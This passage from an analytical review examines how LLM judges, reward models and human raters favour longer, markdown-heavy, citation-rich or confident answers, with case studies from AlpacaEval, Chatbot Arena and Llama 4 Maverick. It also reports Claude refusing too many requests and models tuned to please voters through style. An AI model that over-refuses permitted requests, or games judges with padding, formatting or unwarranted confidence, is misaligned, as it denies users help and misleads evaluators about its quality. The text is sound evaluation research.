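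They tested the idea on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as both the model and the judge. In one condition they pasted each answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information. These answers won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail did badly too. Asking for detailed answers without such padding raised both the information mass and the win rate, and asking for concise answers lowered both.

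So GPT-4 was responding to more than length, but the experiments do not show that the extra information was useful. Entropy measures how much information an answer adds, whether or not that information is relevant or true. Hu and colleagues also define quality as whatever the judge prefers, so their two components describe the judge's preferences. A judge that overvalues detail would produce the same results as one that values it correctly.

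Their most striking figure has the same problem. A prompt asking for a "richly detailed" answer that was also relevant and logical raised GPT-4's win rate from 50.00% to 70.16%. Dubois and colleagues had obtained 64.3% from a GPT-4 Turbo model just by asking for detail, and length control reduced that to 51.6%. The extra detail may have improved the answers or only impressed the judge, and we can't tell which from either version of the win rate.

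Hu and colleagues also propose AdapAlpaca, which controls for length by having the judge compare the model's answer with a baseline answer from the same length range. This avoids extrapolating to what would happen at equal length, but it requires baseline answers of several lengths for each instruction. Models trained with DPO still gained on AdapAlpaca, but less than on the original AlpacaEval.

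### Lawyers and longer documents

People face the same ambiguity when they compare long answers. In *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers evaluated documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 legal tasks. The researchers created three quality levels by asking the model for excellent, good or intermediate work in areas such as analytical depth, precision and completeness. In pairwise comparisons, the lawyers chose the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

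The better documents were usually longer. To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues brought back some of the lawyers for 300 further comparisons. They regenerated only the lower-quality document in each pair, making it the longer one. They estimate that about 66% of the original preference above chance was associated with length.

The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. Suppose lawyers originally chose the better document 70% of the time, or 20 points above chance. If length accounts for 66% of that margin, it contributes 13.2 points and everything else contributes 6.8. After the reversal, the 13.2 points count against the better document, so it wins only 50 + 6.8 − 13.2 = 43.6% of the time. An estimate above 50% therefore implies that the lawyers tended to choose the lower-quality document once it was longer.

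Yang and colleagues do not call all of this bias. Good legal work often covers edge cases, nuances and details, which may require a longer document. The reversal does not remove this problem, because a regenerated document can gain content as well as length. If a longer intermediate document covered points that the earlier version had missed, some lawyers may have preferred it for good reason. The model assumes that the other differences between the documents stayed the same.

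On the other hand, the lawyers may have used length as a shortcut. They took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two documents and 4.7 minutes to score one with a detailed rubric, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that favouring longer documents could explain part of the time saved. The higher-level document received the higher rubric score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Either the rubrics missed real differences in quality or the pairwise choices depended more on length than on quality, and the study cannot fully separate these explanations.

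### Two audits that seem to disagree

Two recent studies conflict on whether LLM judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges and suggest that evaluators using standard pairwise prompts no longer need to prioritize it. Soumik, who tested five of the same models, found a clear preference for longer answers in three of them.

Soumik's figures come from the 50 pairs in which both answers should have the same factual content. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

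| Judge | Padded pairs: net preference for the longer answer | Truncated pairs: chose the complete answer | MT-Bench: correlation of length and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | 0.0035 |

The last column is from Norman and colleagues, who calculated the Pearson correlation between length difference and verdict on MT-Bench, with each pair shown in both orders. The largest value for any judge was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini.

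#### Why the correlations are suspiciously small

Longer answers are often better, so even an unbiased judge's verdicts would normally correlate somewhat with length. These judges also matched the human verdict on 79% to 85% of the MT-Bench pairs where people had a preference. If people's choices had any relation to length, the judges' verdicts should show much of the same relation.

The correlations are even smaller than chance would normally produce. With 2,391 pairs, the correlation between two unrelated quantities would typically differ from zero by about 0.02. For all 21 judges it is within 0.011 of zero, and for 17 of them it is within 0.005. The judges saw the same pairs, so these are not 21 independent results, but such uniformly small values are still odd.

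A mistake in handling the swapped pairs could explain them. Suppose answer X is 300 words longer than answer Y and the judge prefers X in both orders. With X first, the length difference is +300 and the first slot wins. With Y first, the difference should become −300, and the second slot wins. Both cases link length to winning, but if the calculation keeps +300 for the second, they cancel. A judge that always chose the longer answer would have a correlation of exactly zero.

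Norman and colleagues do not say whether they reversed the sign of the length difference when they swapped the answers, so this explanation is unconfirmed. They plan to release every verdict, which should let others check it. They also say their measure follows Dubois and colleagues, who used a regression with terms for the model and the instruction, not a simple correlation. Until someone repeats the calculation, the near-zero values are poor evidence that length bias has disappeared.

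#### What the padded pairs show

Soumik's test is more direct, but it is small. With 50 pairs and few ties, chance alone would typically move the score by about 0.14. The preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are well outside this range, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash is less certain. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible with no preference at all. (One of the paper's main claims still says that all five judges favour concise answers, but its corrected figures contradict this.)

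The test pairs are also imperfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, and Soumik notes that some were shorter than the originals. Some readers may find an added explanation helpful even if it contains no new facts.

In the truncated pairs, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A judge can therefore detect missing content and still prefer a padded answer when nothing is missing.

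Asking for step-by-step reasoning had improved Claude's agreement with reference labels on LLMBar more than any other prompt, but it did not reduce the preference for padded answers. GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.06. Scores also rose for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash but stayed the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A third study from 2026 also suggests that length bias persists in some judges. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of equally good answers, one of which had additions that sounded authoritative but had no substance. It chose the answer with the additions every time. When the extra text was obvious filler, the judge marked the answer down, as GPT-4 had done with answers pasted three times. These judges seem to reward the appearance of substance, which word count measures only roughly.

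### Why verdicts alone cannot separate length from quality

An evaluator might hope to measure length bias by collecting many ordinary comparisons and adding a length term to the Bradley–Terry model. Xu and colleagues prove that this cannot work when every answer has its own quality score. In the notation used earlier, and with x for a fixed property of an answer such as its length, the log-odds that A beats B when A comes first are

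s_A − s_B + β + λ(x_A − x_B).

If we reduce λ by any amount δ and add δx to every answer's quality score, the length term falls by δ(x_A − x_B) and the difference in quality rises by the same amount. The predicted probabilities don't change, so both versions fit any set of verdicts equally well.

For example, let x be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Suppose a long answer A beats two equally good short answers, B and C, at log-odds of 0.7. A may be better by 0.7 with no length bias, or better by 0.2 with a length bias of 0.5. Both explanations fit the comparisons of A with B and C equally well. Comparing B with C does not help, because they have the same length. Each additional answer adds another unknown quality score.

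Xu and colleagues confirmed this on verdicts from real judges. They fixed λ at different values, refitted all the quality scores each time, and checked whether the model fit the verdicts any worse. On 48 sets of answers, the fit stayed the same to four decimal places, even when they used 26 times as many comparisons.

#### Where the corrected scores come from

Software will still return an estimate of λ if the model includes a prior, an assumption about which values are likely before seeing the data. With the usual priors, the model treats any rise in apparent quality with length as bias. If long answers score 0.8 higher than short ones on average, the correction removes most of that difference, whether or not the long answers were better.

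The correction helps when length has little to do with quality. In one test, Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements and added empty elaborations to some of them, regardless of their accuracy. Judges had to find the five best answers in each set. For five cheaper judges, the correction raised the share found by 20 to 32 percentage points, while a majority vote over both orders gave no improvement. Most of the stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five without the correction. However, some of them were tested on only one to three sets, and a judge that mildly prefers elaboration can still rank clearly different answers correctly.

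The correction can make results worse on real data. For news summaries from SummEval, where people tended to rate longer summaries higher, it reduced the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction became harmful once the correlation between length and true quality passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

AlpacaEval's regression can estimate a length effect because a model's 805 answers share the same coefficients instead of each having its own quality score. Only the difficulty of the instruction varies. If the model does better than expected where it writes more, the regression attributes the difference to length. That is correct only if the model's longer answers aren't also its better ones, after accounting for difficulty. The truncation attack deliberately broke this assumption, but it could also fail without an attack, if a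 model writes more on the topics it handles well.

#### Two ways to add the missing information

Xu and colleagues propose writing the same content at two lengths and giving both versions the same quality score. When the judge compares the two versions, quality cancels, leaving only the length effect and position bias. Swapping the order of the versions cancels the position bias. Soumik's padded pairs follow the same logic.

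The researchers tested this with up to 40 pieces of content and measured how far the log-likelihood dropped, in nats, when they moved λ away from its best value. A drop of about two nats is usually enough to reject a value at the 95% level. The drop was zero when every version had its own quality score. When the two versions shared one, it was 10.8 nats with eight pieces of content and 172.7 with 40.

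This design measures a judge's preference for length, provided that the longer version adds nothing of value. It cannot show whether judges are biased towards length in the case of the legal documents, where a longer version may be better.

They also propose checking the correction against a small set of trusted verdicts, and using it only if the corrected model agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected model does. In 6,000 trials with ten trusted verdicts each, this check never switched on the correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality. But it switched on the correction in only 34% of the trials where length was irrelevant, or 59% with 40 trusted verdicts.

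The trusted verdicts must be free of the bias. Xu and colleagues suggest taking them from a few human comparisons or a stronger judge, but either source may favour longer answers. In Nectar, one of their datasets, the correction reduced the share of top answers found from 58% to 52%. But the reference ranking there came from GPT-4, which also rewards detail, so the drop may have come partly from removing a bias that GPT-4 shared.

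## Formatting: Chatbot Arena and its style correction

AlpacaEval's length control corrects the verdicts of an LLM judge. In August 2024, the researchers who ran Chatbot Arena applied a similar regression to human votes, controlling for formatting as well as length. The site, now called Arena, reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes in total.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names of the two models appear only after a visitor has voted, and votes cast with the names visible do not count towards the ranking. This keeps a model's reputation out of the decision, but voters still see each answer's length and layout. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the models by the resulting scores.

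### Four terms for style

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) starts from a puzzle. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked higher than many people expected, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower. LMSYS, the group behind the site, suspected that voters were responding partly to style, so it added four terms to the model:

P(left wins) = σ(s_left − s_right + λ₁·length + λ₂·lists + λ₃·headers + λ₄·bold).

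The length term uses token counts, and the other three use counts of markdown elements. Each term is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by their sum, so it measures relative difference. A 20-token difference gives 0.02 (20/1,020) for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 (20/60) for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then normalised the terms to make their coefficients comparable.

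| Terms in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one wins 56.2% of the time, and an answer with the same lead in lists wins 50.8% of the time. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that markdown effects were secondary.

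The three markdown coefficients add up to 0.211 when the model leaves out length and 0.074 when it includes length. So about two thirds of the apparent preference for formatting could equally be a preference for long answers, which tend to contain more lists and headings.

The table shows how the correction changed some of the overall ranks.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
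|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

These moves are less dramatic than they look because the models had similar scores. Five of them shared sixth place before the correction, so a small change in score could lower a model's rank by several places. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with both corrections it stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on the harder prompts.

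Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the markdown correction than from the length correction, even though length has the larger coefficient. A model's shift also depends on how much its style differs from other models', so Opus probably wrote answers of fairly ordinary length with little markdown.

#### Refusals and explanations

Refusals, as well as style, may have contributed to Claude's low rank. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, which draws on a reading of battles between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, notes the OpenAI model's distinctive lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused too many requests. Refusals are usually short and plain, so when one loses to a long answer, the regression attributes part of the loss to length. Some of Claude's gain under style control may therefore come from counting the effect of refusals as an effect of style. LMSYS mentioned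 a possible term for refusal phrases but did not include one in the first version.

The opposite error can happen when a long answer is better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and more accurate. It described its analysis as observational for this reason and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

### Tone, position and the current rankings

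Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer to the correction. A Gemini model classified the tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. With these terms in the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These are raw win rates, so they may partly reflect the quality of the models that write cheerfully. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%. Arena suggests that some users had asked for a negative tone, for instance by telling the model to roast them. In those cases, correcting for tone would penalise a model for following the user's instruction.

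Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, but its web development, image and video rankings have only one version. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site switched the default for its search ranking to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. This implies that the style-adjusted version was already the default for chat. Scale AI also corrects its competing leaderboard for style, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

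The 2024 regression had no term for position, but Arena has since added one for some of its votes. From March 2026 it turned 10% of direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. In May 2026 Arena began counting these votes and added a term for each bias.

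This is stronger evidence of a human position bias than the gap in NVIDIA's dataset. Arena samples the models at random and its regression accounts for their strength, so the bias is unlikely to come from better models appearing more often on the left. But Arena doesn't report the size of the bias, and describes it only for these converted chats.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it entered a version tuned for this kind of vote in Chatbot Arena. The version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, reached second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta described it as "optimized for conversationality", according to AI News. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had openly labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the public release.

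LMArena, as the site was then called, responded in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. It said that Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta had not interpreted the rules as the site expected. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the public version and said it was updating its policies.

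The answers in the published battles were longer and more engaging than the released model's, and users noticed that the released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style. On 12 April the released model ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

The drop from 2nd to 32nd may reflect differences in substance as well as style, because the two versions were different models. The Decoder points out that the differences in score between models were often marginal. Still, the experimental version lost rank when Arena controlled for emojis and tone, which suggests that style accounted for at least part of its lead. A cleaner test would be to rewrite the released model's answers in the experimental version's style, without changing their content, and have voters compare them with the originals.

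The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a developer that wants an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ. An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026), also let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) for public models. Developers could use that prompt to change a model's style, for example by requesting more headings or a warmer tone. The current version omits this permission.

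Developers can still test several unreleased variants anonymously and see the results in private. A company could therefore release the variant whose style voters like best without breaking the rules. The requirement protects users from a ranking that describes a different model from the one released, but it doesn't reduce the reward for pleasing voters with style.

### The same content with and without markdown

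On Arena, answers from different models that differ in formatting usually also differ in content. Both versions in each of Soumik's formatting pairs have the same content, so a fair judge should have no net preference.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a net preference for markdown of 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.40. GPT-4o was close to neutral at 0.10. If a judge never declares a tie, a net preference of 0.76 means it chooses the markdown version 88% of the time. On a benchmark with such a judge, a model could gain far more from adding headings and bullet points than from modestly improving its answers.

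Soumik describes formatting as the strongest bias for every judge he tested. His figures show this for every judge except Llama, whose preference for padded answers (0.44) was slightly higher than its preference for markdown (0.40). With 50 pairs of padded answers, that difference is too small to tell which bias is stronger.

#### Two human readers

Preferring markdown would be reasonable if it made the content easier to read. To check this, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the five LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53%.

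Soumik takes this as confirmation that the judges are biased and that markdown has no real readability advantage, but the evidence is too thin to support the second claim. Even if all 60 human choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 13 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 70%. The two raters may also have unusual tastes. The results do make it unlikely that people prefer markdown as strongly as a judge that chooses it 97% of the time, but one that chooses it 73% of the time might not differ from human readers.

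People and LLM judges may also respond to formatting for different reasons. A chat window displays markdown as bold text and headings, but a language model receives it as symbols such as asterisks and hash signs. A heading that helps a person find the right paragraph doesn't help a model in the same way. The model may instead have learned that answers containing these symbols tend to be better.

Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason before giving a verdict reduced its net preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60. If there were no ties, that means it chose the markdown version 80% of the time instead of 88%, which is still far above the human rate.

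### Citations in scientific answers

Citations are also visible at a glance, and they can make an answer look trustworthy even if no one checks them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared how citations relate to human and LLM preferences. Most of the data came from SciArena, where 102 researchers had judged answers to scientific questions. The analysis used 12,249 comparisons between answers from 23 models. Four open-weight LLM judges then compared the same pairs in both orders.

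The researchers used a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the average effect of each feature while allowing for differences between groups. For example, some language models write better answers than others, and length may matter more for some types of question. The features included the number, diversity and age of an answer's citations, its length, and how much of its content the other answer lacked.

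Diversity here is the entropy of the cited sources, which is higher when an answer spreads its citations over more sources. An answer that cites four sources once each scores 2 bits. An answer that cites one source three times and another once scores 0.81 bits.

Each effect below is the change in the probability that a judge prefers an answer when that answer's lead on a given feature grows by one standard deviation.

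| Judge | More diverse citations | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | +1.8 points | −3.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 points | −2.1 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 points | not significant |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 points | not significant |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 points | −12.8 points |

People preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them. These findings are compatible because the regression estimates the effect of each feature while holding the other constant. If two answers have equally diverse citations, the extra citations in one of them mostly repeat sources it has already cited. Readers may find this repetition distracting.

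All four LLM judges preferred diverse citations more strongly than people did. Unlike the human researchers, the LLM judges had no access to the cited sources, so they must have relied on the text of the answers alone and could not check whether the sources supported the claims. Developers who rely on such judges might therefore reward answers that cite widely even when the citations are poor.

The judges' preferences also differed. Skywork, the only one trained specifically to judge answers, strongly preferred answers without extra citations and had almost no preference for length. Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers. People showed no significant preference for length on these questions. An added instruction meant to reduce length bias left at least 97% of each judge's verdicts unchanged.

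The study has the same weakness as Arena's regression, because nobody added or removed citations while keeping the rest of an answer fixed. Hou and colleagues found the same pattern among human judges in a second dataset, ResearchQA, though it had only 169 comparisons. These judges also penalised answers whose citations did not match their reference lists, which is reasonable for scientific answers.

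### Should good formatting count?

One objection to style control is that formatting is part of an answer's quality, since a correct answer can be hard to find in a long, unbroken block of text. LMSYS itself accepts that people care about how an answer is written as well as what it says.

A style-adjusted ranking estimates how models would compare if their answers had the same length and amount of markdown. It doesn't have to treat formatting as worthless. Suppose a model beats a rival 57.4% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.30, and its answers are usually one standard deviation longer. Subtracting the length coefficient of 0.249 leaves 0.051, or a 51.3% chance of winning. As with AlpacaEval's correction, this adjustment is fair only if the extra length was padding.

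The unadjusted ranking may be more useful to someone who will read a model's answers as they come in a chat window, provided their tastes resemble those of Arena's voters. A developer who plans to tell the model to reply in two plain sentences has more reason to use the adjusted ranking, since the replies won't have the model's usual formatting.

Neither ranking shows which model is right more often. Voters may not notice a factual error, and style control only removes the effects of the features in its regression, so a model can still gain from others, such as a confident manner.

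The correction also applies one set of coefficients to all the prompts in a ranking. Headings might help in a long technical guide but be out of place in a condolence letter, and an average coefficient would be wrong for both. Arena partly addresses this by treating search separately. A mixed-effects model like Hou and colleagues' goes further, because it can estimate how a feature's effect varies with the type of question.

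Researchers would need to measure the benefits of formatting directly to determine how much it should count. They could give people the same content with or without formatting and test how quickly and accurately they use it. If readers of the formatted version did better, at least part of the preference for it would be justified.

### When two votes decide first place

Small style effects can affect the ranking because the leading models are often close together. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports an analysis by Huang and colleagues at MIT and IBM Research, who looked for the votes with the most influence on the ranking. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough to replace GPT-4-0125-preview in first place with GPT-4-1106-preview, another version of the same model.

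In both of the removed votes, the leader had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets strongly influence Bradley–Terry scores because each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to how much the result differs from the prediction. If a model had a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down by 0.95 units, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent.

The researchers chose these votes deliberately, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The finding shows that the top two models were practically tied, so there was little basis for calling either one the best. It doesn't show that most of the ranking is arbitrary. The data also come from a time when versions of GPT-4 led the ranking, and each vote has less influence when a model has more votes.

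Other rankings were only slightly less fragile. Changing the leader took 9 of 49,938 verdicts in a version of Chatbot Arena with LLM judges, 28 of 29,845 votes in the vision ranking and 61 of 24,469 in the search ranking. For MT-Bench, it took 92 of 3,355, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues attribute its greater stability to its carefully written questions and expert annotators. They suggest letting voters state how confident they are and filtering out poor prompts. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, which should catch some careless voters but not an isolated misclick by a careful one.

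By a rough calculation, if a model has 5,000 votes and usually has about a 72% chance of winning, removing two upset losses like those above would raise its score by about 0.002 on the log-odds scale. The style coefficient for lists is 0.031, about 16 times as large, even though it is only about an eighth of the coefficient for length. When two models' scores differ by as little as 0.002, a consistent difference in how often they use bullet points could easily decide which one ranks higher.

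## Confident wording and missed errors

A confident tone can also make a rater favor an answer, and it may lead the rater to overlook a factual error. Tone is harder to count than headings or bullet points. Linguists call phrases such as "I'm certain" strengtheners, and phrases such as "I'm not sure" weakeners or hedges. Most experiments on these phrases used models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures describe older systems.

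### Cautious and assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some answers, a hidden instruction told the model to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. For others, it asked for simple or complex language, or there was no such instruction.

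The crowdworkers saw two answers at a time and judged each one individually. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked whether the answer contained various kinds of error, and a third rated its assertiveness and complexity. Because the crowdworkers never chose between the two answers, the results are only indirect evidence about pairwise judgement. The three researchers also marked 300 of the 1,500 answers, in place of experts.

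| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

When the model was told to be assertive, crowdworkers marked about half as many answers wrong as when it had no instruction, although the researchers found slightly more errors in the assertive answers. Crowdworkers reported roughly 57% as many errors as the researchers in cautious answers, 21% in answers written without an instruction and 9% in assertive ones. Complex language had little effect on the crowdworkers' figures.

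The researchers' percentages correspond to about 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones. With numbers this small, chance could explain much of the difference, but it could not explain why crowdworkers found so few errors in the assertive answers.

Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison, but the remaining answers still tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims. One model, asked how to make sloe gin, wrote that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Such an answer deserves a low rating, so the correlation of 0.68 between rated assertiveness and rated quality doesn't measure a bias.

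### Hedges in preference data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined actual comparisons from four datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%).

When raters compared texts in pairs, they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. So raters favoured answers that just stated their content over those that hedged or explicitly claimed certainty.

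These differences are modest, and nobody had edited the texts to differ only in tone. A model may hedge more when its answer is weak, and raters would then be right to reject that answer.

### Adding a hedge to the same answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, avoided this problem by inserting strengtheners and hedges into existing answers. Each of 823 instructions had one right and one wrong answer. They asked five LLM judges which was correct, showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The table gives the share of verdicts for the right answer.

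| Judge | Neither hedged | Only the right answer hedged | Only the wrong answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% |

The LLM judges penalised hedging even when the answer was wrong and the doubt was justified. With GPT-4o as the judge, the penalty on the log-odds scale was 0.61 for right answers and 0.60 for wrong ones. With Llama 3 8B, it was 1.34 for right answers and 1.56 for wrong ones. Only GPT-4 Turbo clearly penalised hedges more on right answers (0.73) than on wrong ones (0.35).

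When Llama 3 8B judged a wrong answer against a plainly worded right one, it chose the wrong answer 23.0% of the time if that answer was also plainly worded, 15.9% if it contained a strengthener and 5.9% if it contained a hedge. Penalising hedged wrong answers makes the verdicts more accurate, but it also rewards models for not expressing uncertainty.

GPT-4o's accuracy changed by only a few points because most of these pairs were easy for it. Hedges can matter more when the answers are closer. In a separate test, Llama 3 70B compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, where both, one or neither could be correct. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the time with plain answers and 22.8% after the researchers added hedges.

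About a fifth of the hedges were phrases such as "I don't know", "seems unlikely" or "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a judge could read as withdrawing the answer rather than just expressing doubt. A test that used only mild hedges, such as "I'm not completely sure", might find a smaller effect.

#### Newer tests

Two studies covered earlier suggest that a confident tone still affects some LLM judges. Confident rewrites swayed verdicts in Tripathi and colleagues' study, though barely more than rewrites in other styles, and authoritative padding swayed them in Xu and colleagues' study.

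*JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in LLM judges, has more mixed results. It reports how well various attributes of an answer match the preferred choice. The figures are 64.9% for assertiveness, 64.6% for qualification and 58.5% for acknowledging limitations. If 50% means no relationship, as the accompanying strength scores suggest, preferred answers tended to be both more assertive and more qualified. These figures don't isolate the effect of hedging, because fuller answers may contain more of all these attributes.

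*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a stronger manipulation, in which a model rewrites wrong answers as statements of absolute certainty without changing the claim. The prompt suggests phrases such as "It is an indisputable fact that". Such wording may be a poor stand-in for the ordinary confidence of a fluent answer, since explicit strengtheners lost to plain statements in the 2024 tests.

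### Reward models and stated confidence

Reward models penalise hedges too. Zhou and colleagues tested one from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, on questions about capital cities. Each response contained only an opening, such as "I think it's", and no city. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain openings and hedges means the plain opening would win 99.7% of the time. This preference is far stronger than the mild one in the human data, although incomplete answers are probably unlike most of the model's training data.

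In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how numerical confidence scores affect reward models' preferences. They took pairs of identical answers and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently favoured the answer with the higher score, whether the original dataset marked the answer as preferred or rejected.

#### Two corrections

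Leng and colleagues' first correction trains the reward model further on four versions of each pair, with the preferred answer c and the rejected answer r each carrying a high or a low confidence score. The training minimises

−log σ(R(c, high) − R(c, low)) − log σ(R(r, low) − R(r, high)),

where R is the reward. Suppose the model adds 2 points for high confidence whatever the answer. The loss is then 2.25. If it ignores confidence, the loss falls to 1.39. If it adds 2 points for high confidence on the preferred answer and subtracts 2 on the rejected one, the loss is 0.25.

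The second correction leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains a reward r̂ for the text alone, and compares this with a running average Δ of earlier rewards. The new reward is

r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 1 above the average with a stated confidence of 0.9, it gains 0.8. If it scores 1 below the average with the same confidence, it loses 0.8.

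Leng and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B answering CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, without showing any reasoning. The last column is the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half.

| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy | Right answer more confident |
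|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.173 | 76.4% | 58% |
| Corrected reward model | 0.121 | 77.1% | 56% |
| Corrected reward calculation | 0.046 | 77.0% | 58% |

Both corrections reduced the calibration error without lowering accuracy, but the model's confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The error seems to have fallen mainly because confidence was lower overall. The model remained extremely overconfident on maths problems without written working, where it was right only 10% to 12% of the time. The calibration error on these problems fell from 0.88 to 0.84 with the first correction and to 0.80 with the second.

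Neither correction requires known correct answers, which makes both easy to apply, but they treat an answer as good when a rater preferred it or the reward model scored it highly. If a rater missed an error in the preferred answer, the first correction trains the reward model to favour high confidence in that incorrect answer.

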